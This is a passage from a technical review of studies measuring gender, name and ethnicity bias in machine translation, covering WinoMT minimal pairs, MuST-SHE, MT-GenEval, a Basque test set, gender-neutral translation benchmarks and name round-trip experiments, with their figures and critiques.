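Manna and colleagues tested whether models translating from English to Italian use the pronoun or merely follow a stereotype. They added two measures to ordinary accuracy. Minimal-pair accuracy counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the noun is masculine in the "he" version and feminine in the "she" version. Prior Bias uses the versions with "they". The team applied all three measures to Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. These models have the same design and 7 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so differences between them should reflect the added training. For comparison, the table includes three encoder-decoder models from the group's earlier study, which did not measure Prior Bias.

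| Model | Overall accuracy | Masculine | Feminine | Minimal pairs | Masculine Prior Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |

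The overall figures equal the number of correct "he" and "she" sentences divided by all 3,888, so none of the 240 neutral sentences counted as correct. The highest realistic score is therefore about 94%. A system that used only masculine forms would score 47%, which is about what Llama 2 and TowerBase scored.

The extra translation data that turned Llama 2 into TowerBase did not improve gender accuracy, although such data is known to improve translation generally. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women, and the gain was largest where the pronoun contradicts the stereotype. For women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy rose from 9.9% in Llama 2 to 40.9% in TowerInstruct.

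Masculine accuracy fell by 7.9 points over the same steps, so some of the change is a shift from masculine to feminine forms rather than a better interpretation of the sentence. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of the scoring, which counts a translation as an error when the tools find no gender in it. This happened in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations, compared with 9.4% of Llama 2's.

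Minimal pairs help to distinguish better reading of a sentence from a mere shift in which gender the model favours. Suppose Llama 2's accuracies of 80.8% and 23.3% applied to the two halves of the same set of pairs. Both halves could be right in at most 23.3% of pairs, because the "she" half is right no more often than that. They would both be right in at least 80.8 + 23.3 − 100 = 4.1% of pairs, because the two sets of correct answers must overlap by at least that much. The exact figure within this range has to be counted directly, and the count gave 13.1%.

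A system that always chooses the masculine gets no pairs right, and neither does one that always follows the stereotype, although both score about 50% on the individual sentences. The measure isn't perfect, because a system that chose genders at random would get a quarter of the pairs right, more than Llama 2 did. TowerInstruct got 36.7% right, so it failed on almost two pairs in three. The older and smaller mBART did slightly better.

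Manna and colleagues also report that 73.4% of the pairs Llama 2 got right involve stereotypically female jobs. Since the test has equal numbers of both kinds of job, Llama 2 got about 19% of the pairs right for stereotypically female jobs like librarian and about 7% for stereotypically male jobs like mechanic. It rarely wrote a feminine form for a stereotypically male job. TowerInstruct's two rates were nearly equal, at about 37% and 36%.

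A masculine default remains even so. For stereotypically female jobs, such as librarian, TowerInstruct translated the "he" sentence correctly 58.4% of the time, but got both the "he" and "she" sentences right only 37% of the time. In more than a third of the cases where it correctly used the masculine form for a man, it failed to use the feminine form for a woman in the same job.

The "they" sentences provide a baseline for the effect of the pronoun. Llama 2 used feminine forms for 14.7% of people called "they" and 23.3% of people called "she". TowerInstruct used them for 24.8% and 52.0%. "She" therefore added about 9 percentage points in the first model and 27 in the second. This comparison is approximate because Prior Bias leaves out translations with no detectable gender, while accuracy counts them as errors. "They" is also not perfectly neutral, because a model may translate it as referring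 to both people in the sentence.

Manna and colleagues then looked inside the models for signs of how the pronoun affects the translation. As a language model writes each word, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier words, which determine how much information each of them contributes. The weights within one head add up to 1. The researchers took 195 correctly translated pairs per model and measured the weight on "she" when the model wrote the Italian job title of the person the pronoun refers to. In one head, halfway through the network, the average weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models wrote the other person's title, the weight was at most 0.04. The head therefore seems to respond to whom the pronoun refers to, not just to its presence.

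The larger rise came with TowerBase, whose translations were no better than Llama 2's. Manna and colleagues infer that the translation data taught the model to find the right pronoun, and that only instruction tuning taught it to use it. This is plausible but unproven, because attention weights are correlational evidence. To show a cause, the researchers would have to alter these heads and see whether the gender of the translation changed. The analysis also covers only pairs that the models translated correctly, so it offers little evidence about why they failed on the others.

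It is also unclear which part of instruction tuning made the difference. TowerInstruct was tuned on translation-related tasks, and tuning a general chatbot may have other effects. All three models are small and descend from a model released in 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to today's best systems. Manna and colleagues collected two ChatGPT errors in September 2025, which show that the fault remained in a much more capable product, but two chosen examples cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

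### Sentences that leave the gender open

Minimal pairs cannot be used when the source gives no cue to gender, and the early templates covered such cases only with bare sentences like "he or she is a doctor". For *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) wanted richer texts for every kind of occupation. They searched 250,000 real texts, but the suitable passages covered only 43 of the 436 groups in the international classification of occupations. They then had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations in English. Experts in gender studies and sociology removed texts that were not fluent or that revealed the person's gender, which left 9,805.

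Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. The score compares the share of each gender among the translations, p, with a reference share, r:

score = (p − r) / r

If half the people in an occupation should be men and the system writes masculine forms 96% of the time, the masculine score is (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92. The feminine score is −0.92 because the reference share, r, is one half. With other reference shares, the two scores can differ greatly in size. Suppose 10% of workers in an occupation are women and a system writes feminine forms 20% of the time. The feminine score is 1.0 and the masculine score is −0.11. Both describe the same 10-percentage-point difference, so it matters which one a study reports. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, has since adopted the same score.

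The table converts the French scores back into percentages of masculine forms. The three right-hand columns group the occupations by how masculine or feminine people considered them in a 1975 survey.

| System | All occupations | Seen as masculine | Seen as neutral | Seen as feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 96% | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |
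| EuroLLM-1.7B | 93% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| NLLB-1.3B | 83% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |

The systems treated neutral jobs almost exactly like men's jobs. They defaulted to masculine forms, with a limited set of exceptions such as nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors. Stereotypes alone would predict a roughly even split between masculine and feminine forms for neutral jobs such as visual artist.

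The systems also usually gave an occupation the same gender regardless of the kind of text or its content. On average, they used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 occupations, and in every text for 293. One would expect this from systems that always pick the most likely form, as in the arithmetic of the previous section.

Labour statistics don't explain the results. More than 90% of specialised secretaries in France were women in 2023, yet most systems made them masculine in over 80% of the French translations. Across occupations, the output correlated slightly better with the 1975 stereotypes than with current employment, which agrees with what Farkas and Németh found for Hungarian public opinion. The bias was similar in French and Greek, with an average correlation of 0.76 between a system's results in the two languages.

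The study had no human translations for comparison, so it does not show how often a professional would also use the masculine, as French and Greek writers often do when they do not know someone's gender. Claude 3.5 wrote the texts, was one of the systems tested, and labelled the genders in all the translations, including its own. Its labels were at least 98% accurate on a separate set of texts, so they are probably reliable, although that set was also artificial. The score leaves out translations that kept the gender open, which were fewer than 15% on average.

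Counts of finished translations can't reveal how close a system came to choosing the other form. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), the researchers examined the probabilities instead. Their premise is that a good system should be nearly certain of the gender when the source settles it, and less certain when the source leaves it open. For each WinoMT sentence they drew 128 random translations and measured how much they varied, using entropy. If a share p of the translations is feminine and the rest are masculine, the entropy of the gender is

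H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the translations have the same gender, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at an even split.

One of their examples is "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair." When the encoder-decoder model OPUS-MT translated it into Spanish, the mechanic was feminine in 43 of the 128 translations, which gives an entropy of 0.64. When "they" replaced "she", the mechanic was masculine every time and the entropy was 0. The model's uncertainty should be higher when the sentence leaves the mechanic's gender open, but here it was lower.

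For the full test they used a broader form of entropy that takes in the meaning of the whole translation. It can detect gender in verbs and adjectives, but it also reacts to variation that has nothing to do with gender. To limit this problem, they compared sentences that differ only in the pronoun. The relative difference is

ΔH = (H with a cue − H without a cue) / average of the two

A negative value is desirable. The table shows this formula's results for the averages in the 2026 version of the study, which added Tower+ 9B.

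| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | +0.09 | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| M2M100 | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Tower+ 9B | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The two older models had the right pattern only in Ukrainian and Russian, the languages they translated less accurately. The 2025 version concluded from this that a model can be accurate on clear sentences without being suitably uncertain on ambiguous ones. The results for Tower+ 9B complicate that conclusion, because it was the most accurate model in every language and had the right pattern in all four. Its published values are larger, up to −0.74 in French, but they are plain differences between the two entropies, not the relative differences used in the study's formula. Under that formula, its advantage is modest, and M2M100 did better in Russian.

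Measuring uncertainty also helps to check attempts to remove bias. After Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied a debiasing method to OPUS-MT, its Ukrainian translations of the mechanic sentence with "she" were all feminine, up from 72 of 128. But every translation with "they" also included a feminine form. Counting feminine forms would make this look like progress, although the model had only replaced one unsupported default with another.

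Well-judged uncertainty doesn't help the reader if the system returns only its most likely translation. The 2025 version suggests that the system instead ask the user which gender is meant or show several translations.

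## Gender tests on real text

Templates cover very little of what people translate. WinoMT, for example, tests only the gender of nouns for people's roles, but Italian also marks gender in many other words. In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) give the example "I was born and brought up in Mumbai." A woman would say "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and a man "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai", though neither sentence mentions a job. Bentivogli and colleagues warn that tests with so little variety may give biased results.

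Real text contains few gendered words. Even in a set of passages chosen for their gendered words, only about 2,000 of 30,000 words were gendered, too few to change a general quality score much. Tests on real text therefore need to score those words separately.

### Correct and gender-swapped references

Bentivogli and colleagues built a test set called MuST-SHE from TED talks. It has 1,062 English passages with Italian translations and 1,074 with French ones. Masculine and feminine cases are about equally common. Each passage has a correct reference translation and a copy with every gendered word changed to the opposite gender, so "nata e cresciuta" becomes "nato e cresciuto". A program searches the machine translation for both versions of each word.

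*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) introduced two scores based on these counts:

coverage = (C + W) / N

accuracy = C / (C + W)

Coverage is (C + W) / N and accuracy is C / (C + W), where N is the number of gendered words in the correct references, C is the number the system produced in the correct gender, and W is the number it produced in the wrong gender. If the references contain 100 gendered words and the system produces 34 in the correct gender and 24 in the wrong one, coverage is 58% and accuracy is 59%. An accuracy below 50% means that the system chose the wrong gender more often than the right one, as *Test Suites Task* (2023) points out.

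The other 42 words in this example have no score, usually because the system chose a synonym or mistranslated the word. For example, a system might translate "professor" into Spanish as "maestra" when the reference has "profesora", and the program would not recognise it. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that at least 20% of the samples in each test set it used went unscored in this way.

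Bentivogli and colleagues divided passages into two groups. In the first, speakers talk about themselves and only the voice indicates their gender. In the second, the words contain a cue to gender. The table shows the accuracy formula applied to their results for a two-step system, which transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript.

| | Feminine, Italian | Masculine, Italian | Feminine, French | Masculine, French |
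|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in the words | 32% | 77% | 35% | 79% |
| Cue in the words | 76% | 83% | 78% | 80% |

In the first row, the translator had only an ambiguous transcript, so the low feminine scores reflect a masculine default, not a failure to use a cue. When the words contained a cue, the gap between feminine and masculine accuracy fell from 45 percentage points to 7 in Italian and from 44 to 1 in French. A second system, which translated directly from the audio, reached 50% accuracy on feminine forms in Italian when the words contained no cue, so it seems to have picked up some information from the voice.

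*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) tests gender in translations of Wikipedia text into eight languages. One part has 300 pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and a version that annotators rewrote for the other gender, changing "she" to "he" and, in one case, "nuns" to "monks". Another part has 1,100 sentences in which only the preceding text indicates a person's gender. For example, "The librarian is then run over by a car" follows a sentence that calls the librarian "he".

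Their scoring program lists the words that occur in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one, including "bibliotecaria" and "atropellada" in this example. A translation is wrong if it contains any word on the list. Everything else counts as correct, even a translation with a feminine synonym, which makes this method more lenient than the MuST-SHE method, which gives such a translation no score. For the rewritten pairs, both translations have to be correct, as in the minimal-pair measure of the previous section.

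Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems on 600 of the sentences that depend on earlier text. The systems chose the right gender in 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the language. Half the people in the sentences were women, so a system that ignored the earlier text would score about 50%. These figures are from 2022 and are a poor guide to current language models.

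Currey and colleagues also compared general translation quality for the masculine and feminine versions of the rewritten sentences. The masculine versions scored 9.6 BLEU points higher on average. The gap was largest in Russian, at up to 15.3 points, and almost absent in Arabic. Wrong gender endings lower BLEU by themselves, so the gap doesn't prove that the rest of the translation was worse. A German speaker checked the sentences with the most extreme gaps and found that most also differed in parts unrelated to gender. For example, one of the researchers' own models translated "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother", but its translation of the sentence with "father" was closer to the English. Because the check covered only extreme cases, it doesn't show how common such differences are.

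### The same models on templates and on real text

The best comparison between the two kinds of test comes from a March 2026 study in *ConGA*, in which Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) had TowerInstruct and mBART translate the English sentences from MuST-SHE into Italian. A linguist labelled the people in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gendered words in the translations. Manna and colleagues had already scored versions of both models on WinoMT. The real-text figures below are based on Rescigno and colleagues' counts and cover only people whose gender was visible in the Italian.

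| | TowerInstruct, WinoMT | TowerInstruct, real text | mBART, WinoMT | mBART, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous people made masculine | 75% | 86% | – | 88% |
| Women with a cue, correct | 52% | 93% | 46.5% | 78% |
| Men with a cue, correct | 73% | 100% | 83% | 99% |

The masculine default was at least as strong in real text as in templates, but the models ignored far fewer cues in real text. The difference in scoring explains only a small part of that gap, since leaving out the WinoMT translations with no detectable gender would raise TowerInstruct's score from 52% to only about 60%.

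The sentences themselves probably explain more. WinoMT is deliberately difficult, while speakers in real talks more often give clear cues, as in a sentence about "women" who are later called "we". Templates therefore seem to exaggerate how often a system overrides a clear cue in ordinary text, though they can show whether a system can do so. The evidence is thin because it covers only about 110 women per model, labelled by one linguist.

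The 86% figure also needs careful interpretation, because many of the ambiguous people in the talks are "you" or a group called "they", and Italian conventionally uses masculine plurals for groups of unknown gender. The WinoMT figure covers individuals, for whom that convention is a weaker justification for using the masculine.

### Translation into a language without grammatical gender

When a system translates into Italian, a lower quality score for sentences about women may come from wrong gender endings or from worse translation overall. Translating into Basque can separate the two causes, because Basque has no grammatical gender and even its personal pronouns are neutral. If a system still translates sentences about women less well into Basque, wrong gender endings can't be the reason.

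*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* introduced a test of this kind, FLORES+Gender. The researchers started from 1,012 sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. They found references to people's gender in 363 of the Spanish versions and 155 of the English ones. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each of these, replacing names where needed, and adapted the Basque reference translations to match.

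They also made a Basque version of WinoMT, with 1,827 sentences and 78 occupations, to test how systems translate gender-neutral occupations into Spanish and French. For each system, they correlated the share of feminine forms for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation in official Basque labour statistics.

The table gives both sets of results for all 15 systems. The quality gap is the masculine score minus the feminine score on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with the reference in short strings of characters. A positive gap means the system translated the masculine versions better. An asterisk marks a gap that the researchers found statistically significant at the 5% level.

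| System | Correlation, into Spanish | Correlation, into French | Quality gap, from Spanish | Quality gap, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.16 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 | +0.20 | −0.42 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.35 | +0.14 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −1.08* |
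| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| SalamandraTA 7B | 0.28 | 0.35 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| MADLAD-400 | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.19 | −0.13 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.49 | −1.50* |
| HiTZ | 0.37 | – | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 | +0.26 | +0.01 |
| Batua | 0.32 | 0.28 | +0.43* | −1.00 |
| Itzuli | 0.28 | 0.26 | +0.22 | −0.28 |
| Elia | 0.25 | 0.24 | +0.17 | −0.29 |

The quality gaps are small. When translating from English, 13 of the 15 systems did slightly better on the feminine versions, but on a second measure, based on the number of edits needed to match the reference, the systems were almost evenly divided between those that did better on the feminine versions and those that did better on the masculine ones. Across both measures and both source languages, five of the 60 gaps were significant, compared with about three expected by chance.

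Spanish masculine plurals with a general meaning were a partial exception. Such sentences, including one about "los parisinos" (Parisians), made up 60% of the Spanish set. For NLLB-200, Itzuli and Elia, the masculine version's advantage was 1.1 to 1.9 chrF++ points larger in these sentences than in the others. Replacing "los parisinos" with "las parisinas", which means only the women of Paris, turns a general remark about Parisians into an unusual sentence, so the larger gap may have little to do with attitudes to women.

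These results suggest that most of the large gap in *MT-GenEval* came from choosing gendered forms, not from a general difficulty with text about women. The two studies used different systems, languages and scores, so this is only an inference. The Basque test is also small, and its automatic scores could miss subtle differences in meaning.

The results for occupations were much worse. Every system favoured masculine forms in both Spanish and French. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the published bias scores imply that the systems made housekeepers masculine about 85% of the time in Spanish and 90% in French. "Nurse" was the only occupation for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms. GPT-5's correlation of 0.49 means its feminine forms were somewhat concentrated in jobs with a larger share of women, but a system with a high correlation can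 still use far too few feminine forms overall. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, had higher correlations than Llama at both sizes, so more training in the source language may help.

### Tests of gender-neutral translation

All of these tests look for masculine and feminine forms. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2023), in *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?*, created GeNTE to test whether a system can avoid both. It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament, each with a gendered Italian translation and a neutral one by a professional translator. In half of them, the source doesn't state the gender, and the system should translate neutrally. In the other half, a cue such as "Mr" or "her" states the gender, and the system should keep it. *GFG* (2024) explains that GeNTE includes both halves because a system should not become neutral everywhere, since a person's gender may be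 known and relevant.

In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Spanish, German and Greek under the name mGeNTE. One of its English sentences begins with "Pensioners". The original Italian translation has "i pensionati", which is masculine, and the neutral one has "le persone pensionate", roughly "pensioned people". "Persone" is grammatically feminine but applies to anyone.

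Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether translations were gender-neutral, because there are many ways to write neutrally and comparing the output with a single reference would be unreliable. When three translators rewrote the same 200 sentences, their wording was identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. GPT-4o lists every phrase about people, labels each one masculine, feminine or neutral, and counts the sentence as neutral only if all the phrases are. On 1,000 translations that native speakers had labelled, it was right 92% of the time, from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish.

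In one test, five open models from 2024, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had to label each source as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. The models were good at labelling, with average scores between 0.88 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They were much less reliable at writing neutral translations, especially into Italian and Greek. After labelling a source as neutral, many of them wrote a gendered translation more than half the time. Qwen did best overall.

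An analysis of which parts of the input influenced Qwen suggests that labelling was easier because the model could label a sentence as neutral just because it contained no words like "he" or "her". The model relied mainly on the task description and on the presence of such words. Its own "neutral" label had about the same influence on the translation whether the translation was neutral or gendered.

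*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tests English-to-French translation with masculine, feminine and inclusive references, where the inclusive ones use forms such as "un.e ingénieur.e". It has 806 sentences about 62 occupations, each in three versions, for 2,418 pairs. The sentences aren't real text, because GPT models drafted them under human supervision, and Savoldi and colleagues class FairTranslate as a template test.

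| Reference | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine (BLEU) | 45.4 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 55.9 |
| Feminine (BLEU) | 42.3 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Inclusive (BLEU) | 36.7 | 33.8 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Translations with an inclusive form, of 806 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In 310 of the 806 sentences, the English contains no gender cue and is identical in all three versions. A higher masculine score on these can only mean that the model's French was closer to the masculine reference, so the scores don't simply measure how well the models translate sentences about each group. The inclusive versions of the other 496 sentences contain singular "they" as a cue, but the models almost never responded to it with an inclusive form. Adding instructions to the prompt helped somewhat, but even the best result was 86 of 806.

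French has no settled standard for inclusive writing, which makes such tests harder to score. Jourdan and colleagues published a dictionary of alternatives so that other researchers could accept forms like "enseignant/e" as well as "enseignant.e". Unfamiliarity with inclusive French probably doesn't fully explain the models' failure, since they also misread singular "they" as a plural.

### The right output for an ambiguous source

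Researchers disagree about what a system should write when the source doesn't specify someone's gender. Those who defend the masculine usually appeal to convention. The Académie française, the official authority on French, supports the masculine as a neutral form. Savoldi and colleagues found that when the parliament's own translators used gendered words for ambiguous sources, most were masculine plurals, so a system that writes "i pensionati" (the masculine form of "the pensioners") is making the same choice a professional translator made.

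Jourdan and colleagues object that constantly using masculine job titles reinforces stereotypes about who does which job. They also reject the claim that French often lacks feminine titles, since these appear in its earliest written texts. Rescigno and colleagues don't accept the masculine as neutral either, but they count only an imbalance across many choices as bias, not each masculine form. The masculine default is easier to defend for groups than for individuals. "I pensionati" can include women, but "sono nato" is wrong when a woman says where she was born.

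A system could also give both forms, as French writers often do within a sentence with pairs such as "enseignant" and "enseignante". This makes women visible, but it lengthens the text and doesn't include people who are neither men nor women. The system could instead offer two complete translations. That works for one person, but a text with ten people whose gender is ambiguous would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Currey and colleagues left ambiguous sources out of their test because several translations are valid, and they treat the choice as a matter of customisation.

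Neutral wording avoids specifying a gender, and the European Parliament's language guidelines recommend it. *GFG* notes that readers accept it most readily in formal institutional text, so good results on parliamentary speeches may not carry over to novels or private messages. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) adds that neutral translations should be faithful and fluent enough not to seem intrusive. For instance, "tutta la cittadinanza" ("the whole citizenry") is natural Italian for "all citizens".

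Even professional translators sometimes find it difficult to be faithful to the source. In the English sentence, pensioners "are in favour of strengthening criminal law". One of the neutral Spanish references begins "Hay pensionistas que están a favor", which means only that some pensioners are in favour. Another translator wrote "las personas pensionistas", which keeps the original claim. Neutral wording seems the best choice when it is this simple. A test that checks only for gendered words would accept both versions, even though the first changes the meaning.

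The disagreement affects the scores. "I pensionati" matches the parliament's own translation, but it counts as an error in mGeNTE and would add one to the masculine count in *ConGA*.

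## Tests that swap names, ethnic terms, partners and pronouns

Researchers can also build minimal pairs that differ in a name, an ethnic term, a partner or a less common pronoun, rather than in "he" and "she". Any consistent difference between the translations must come from the word that changed, but it can be unclear which property of that word caused it. The names "Journee" and "Zachariah", for example, differ in the gender and ethnicity that Americans associate with them. They also differ in spelling, in how much they resemble ordinary words, and probably in how often they occur in training text.

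These tests have produced far less evidence than there is on masculine and feminine forms. The main evidence on race and ethnicity in written translation is two experiments from 2022 and 2023, on systems older than today's language models.

### Names as clues to gender

*Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2022) gives an example from a research system translating English into German. In "Gloria is the developer of the company", where only the name indicates the developer's gender, the system used the masculine "der Entwickler", although it used the feminine "die Entwicklerin" when the subject was "she".

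The researchers wrote 30 such sentences, filled them with 200 full names and 200 first names, half of them women's, and translated them into German and French with Google, Microsoft and Amazon's services. Before the test, they tried each sentence with "he" and "she" and dropped those where the translated job title stayed the same. Otherwise a system that translates every "teacher" as "Lehrerin" would seem to recognise women's names.

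With men's full names, all three services chose the right form at least 99% of the time. With women's full names, they did so 70% to 86% of the time in German and 82% to 89% in French. The services did worse with first names alone, and the worst one chose the right form for only 58% of the women in German.

The services' high scores for men are weak evidence that they recognise men's names. A small research model, trained on about 210,000 sentence pairs, scored 99% for men and 1% for women because it used masculine forms for nearly everyone.

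Part of the gap may arise because some names are rare in the training text. Wang and colleagues didn't match the men's and women's names for frequency in that text, and they found that models trained on more text generally did better. When they randomly swapped names of the same gender within the training data, accuracy for women rose, which also suggests that the systems had seen too few examples of many names.

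### Names, ethnic terms and tone

Their second experiment tested whether a name can affect how flattering a translation is. English "proud" can become Chinese 自豪, which is approving, or 骄傲, which can mean "arrogant". They wrote 30 short sentences containing such words, inserted the names of celebrities from seven occupations, and counted the share of approving translations for each name.

In one commercial service this share ranged from 47% for the worst-treated name to 67% for the best-treated, and in the other two it ranged from 40% to 70% and from 43% to 60%. With 30 sentences per name, a gap of 20 percentage points is six sentences. The highest and lowest of many names would also differ somewhat if names affected the wording at random, so these ranges are weak evidence of consistent bias for or against anyone.

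In the most striking example, one service translated the English verb "concocted" as "formulate" when James concocted a plan and as "fabricate" when Alice did. But across the celebrities, men and women had similar average scores.

For race and nationality, the reported results cover one service and eight terms: Black, White, Jewish, Asian, American, Chinese, Japanese and Australian. "Black man" and "Japanese man" had the least approving translations, and "Asian" and "Australian" the most approving. Adding "man" or "woman" to a term often changed its score considerably, usually for the worse. Because the ranking is so sensitive to one extra word and is based on only 30 sentences per term, it can't support a general claim about how the service treats any group.

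*Beyond Binary Gender* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used words whose attitude is ambiguous to compare terms for gender identities. It tested three open language models and one dedicated translation model. Translations about non-binary people were of lower quality and more negative than translations about men and women. Adding context to the prompt to constrain the identity term's meaning reduced the difference but did not remove it.

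Machine translation can also choose the wrong sense of an identity term. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) translated 45,540 English sentence pairs into German with Google Translate, which rendered "queer" as "seltsam" (strange) roughly 8,000 times and "straight" as "gerade" (not bent) roughly 10,000 times. The sentences came from a test set that repeats a few patterns, so these counts do not indicate how common the error is in ordinary text.

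### Names associated with US ethnic groups

Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, tested whether names survive translation at all. They took first names from New York City's 2019 birth records, which give the baby's gender and the parent's ethnicity. They kept a name for a group if

log [P(name | group) / P(name | everyone else)] ≥ 2

With natural logarithms, such a name is at least 7.4 times as common in the group as outside it. The 934 names that passed went into 16 sentence templates, such as "Pleased to meet you ___" and lines from professional biographies.

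Google, Microsoft and the open OPUS-MT models translated each sentence into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and then back into English, for a total of 179,328 round trips. A name counted as correct only if it came back with exactly the same spelling, which happened in 70% to 78% of cases on average, depending on the system. Some failures changed the whole sentence. "Journee is a British poet" came back from Spanish as "Girls are a British poet", and "My name is Eve" came back as "I'm summer night".

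To separate the effect of the name from everything else, Sandoval and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability that a name comes back intact, the model is

log [p / (1 − p)] = baseline + gender + ethnicity + (gender × ethnicity) + sentence + language + system

The first three effects are of interest. The model adjusts for sentence, language and system by treating them as random effects, meaning draws from a larger population. The product term lets the effect of a woman's name differ between ethnic groups. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are p divided by 1 − p. For Black women's names, the three odds ratios multiply to 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.69 = 0.59.

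The table shows these ratios as approximate probabilities, calculated from the model's baseline odds of 3.92 for White men's names. It also gives the average number of babies per name in the original birth list, a rough measure of how rare a group's names are.

| Names associated with | Names tested | Babies per name | Odds ratio | Name intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 211 | 39 | 1.00 | 80% |
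| White women | 231 | 32 | 0.92 | 78% |
| Black men | 66 | 26 | 0.93 | 78% |
| Black women | 94 | 19 | 0.59 | 70% |
| Hispanic men | 117 | 40 | 1.21 | 83% |
| Hispanic women | 113 | 31 | 0.69 | 73% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men | 57 | 27 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 45 | 21 | 0.97 | 79% |

Sandoval and colleagues write that systems mistranslate Black women's names about 41% more often than White men's, but the 41% is the drop in the odds of a correct name. The error rate is about 20% for White men's names and 30% for Black women's, or about 50% more errors. Systems translated Hispanic and Asian men's names more accurately than White men's, so the results don't fit a simple penalty for minority names.

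The results are less statistically certain than the number of round trips suggests. The test uses only 94 Black women's names, each name appears in 192 round trips, and the statistical model has no term for the individual name. A system's repeated trouble with "Journee" therefore counts as many separate pieces of evidence about Black women's names.

The study also does not control for name frequency. Black women's names were the rarest in the birth list and did worst, while Hispanic men's were the most common and did best. But Asian women's names were almost as rare as Black women's and did nearly as well as White men's. Birth counts are a crude substitute for frequency in training text, where Spanish names are probably well represented, so they don't establish whether rarity is the main cause.

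### What a round trip measures

If a system preserves names 88% of the time in each direction, and the errors are independent, about 77% of names will come back intact. A system that preserves every name when translating into Arabic but loses 23% when translating back gets the same score. Someone who reads only the Arabic translation would see none of the second system's errors.

Sandoval and colleagues treat the round-trip error rate as a minimum, because any visible error must have occurred in at least one direction. But Arabic, Russian and Chinese scripts can't preserve every English spelling, so "Hannah" and "Hanna" may have the same correct form in another script. If the system then returns the more common English spelling, the test records an error even though the name was acceptable in the translation.

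Such spelling variants were the most common error in a sample of 300 names that the researchers checked by hand. Other errors replaced a name with a similar-sounding one ("Brielle" became "Preel"), turned it into a common noun or omitted it. The mix of error types was similar for names that were easy and hard to translate. Exact matching may still penalise Black Americans' names most, since, as the researchers note, these often have inventive spellings. They also argue, reasonably, that a misspelt name can harm its owner, but this is a different harm from having one's name replaced with "girls" in a biography.

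US categories also fit other countries badly. The men's names most characteristic of the White group in New York were Moshe, Chaim and Mordechai, which are Hebrew. The Asian and Pacific Islander group included both Tenzin, a Tibetan name, and Mohammad. A result for such a group is weak evidence of how a system would treat Turkish names in Germany, or even White names in another American city.

### British names and a control for frequency

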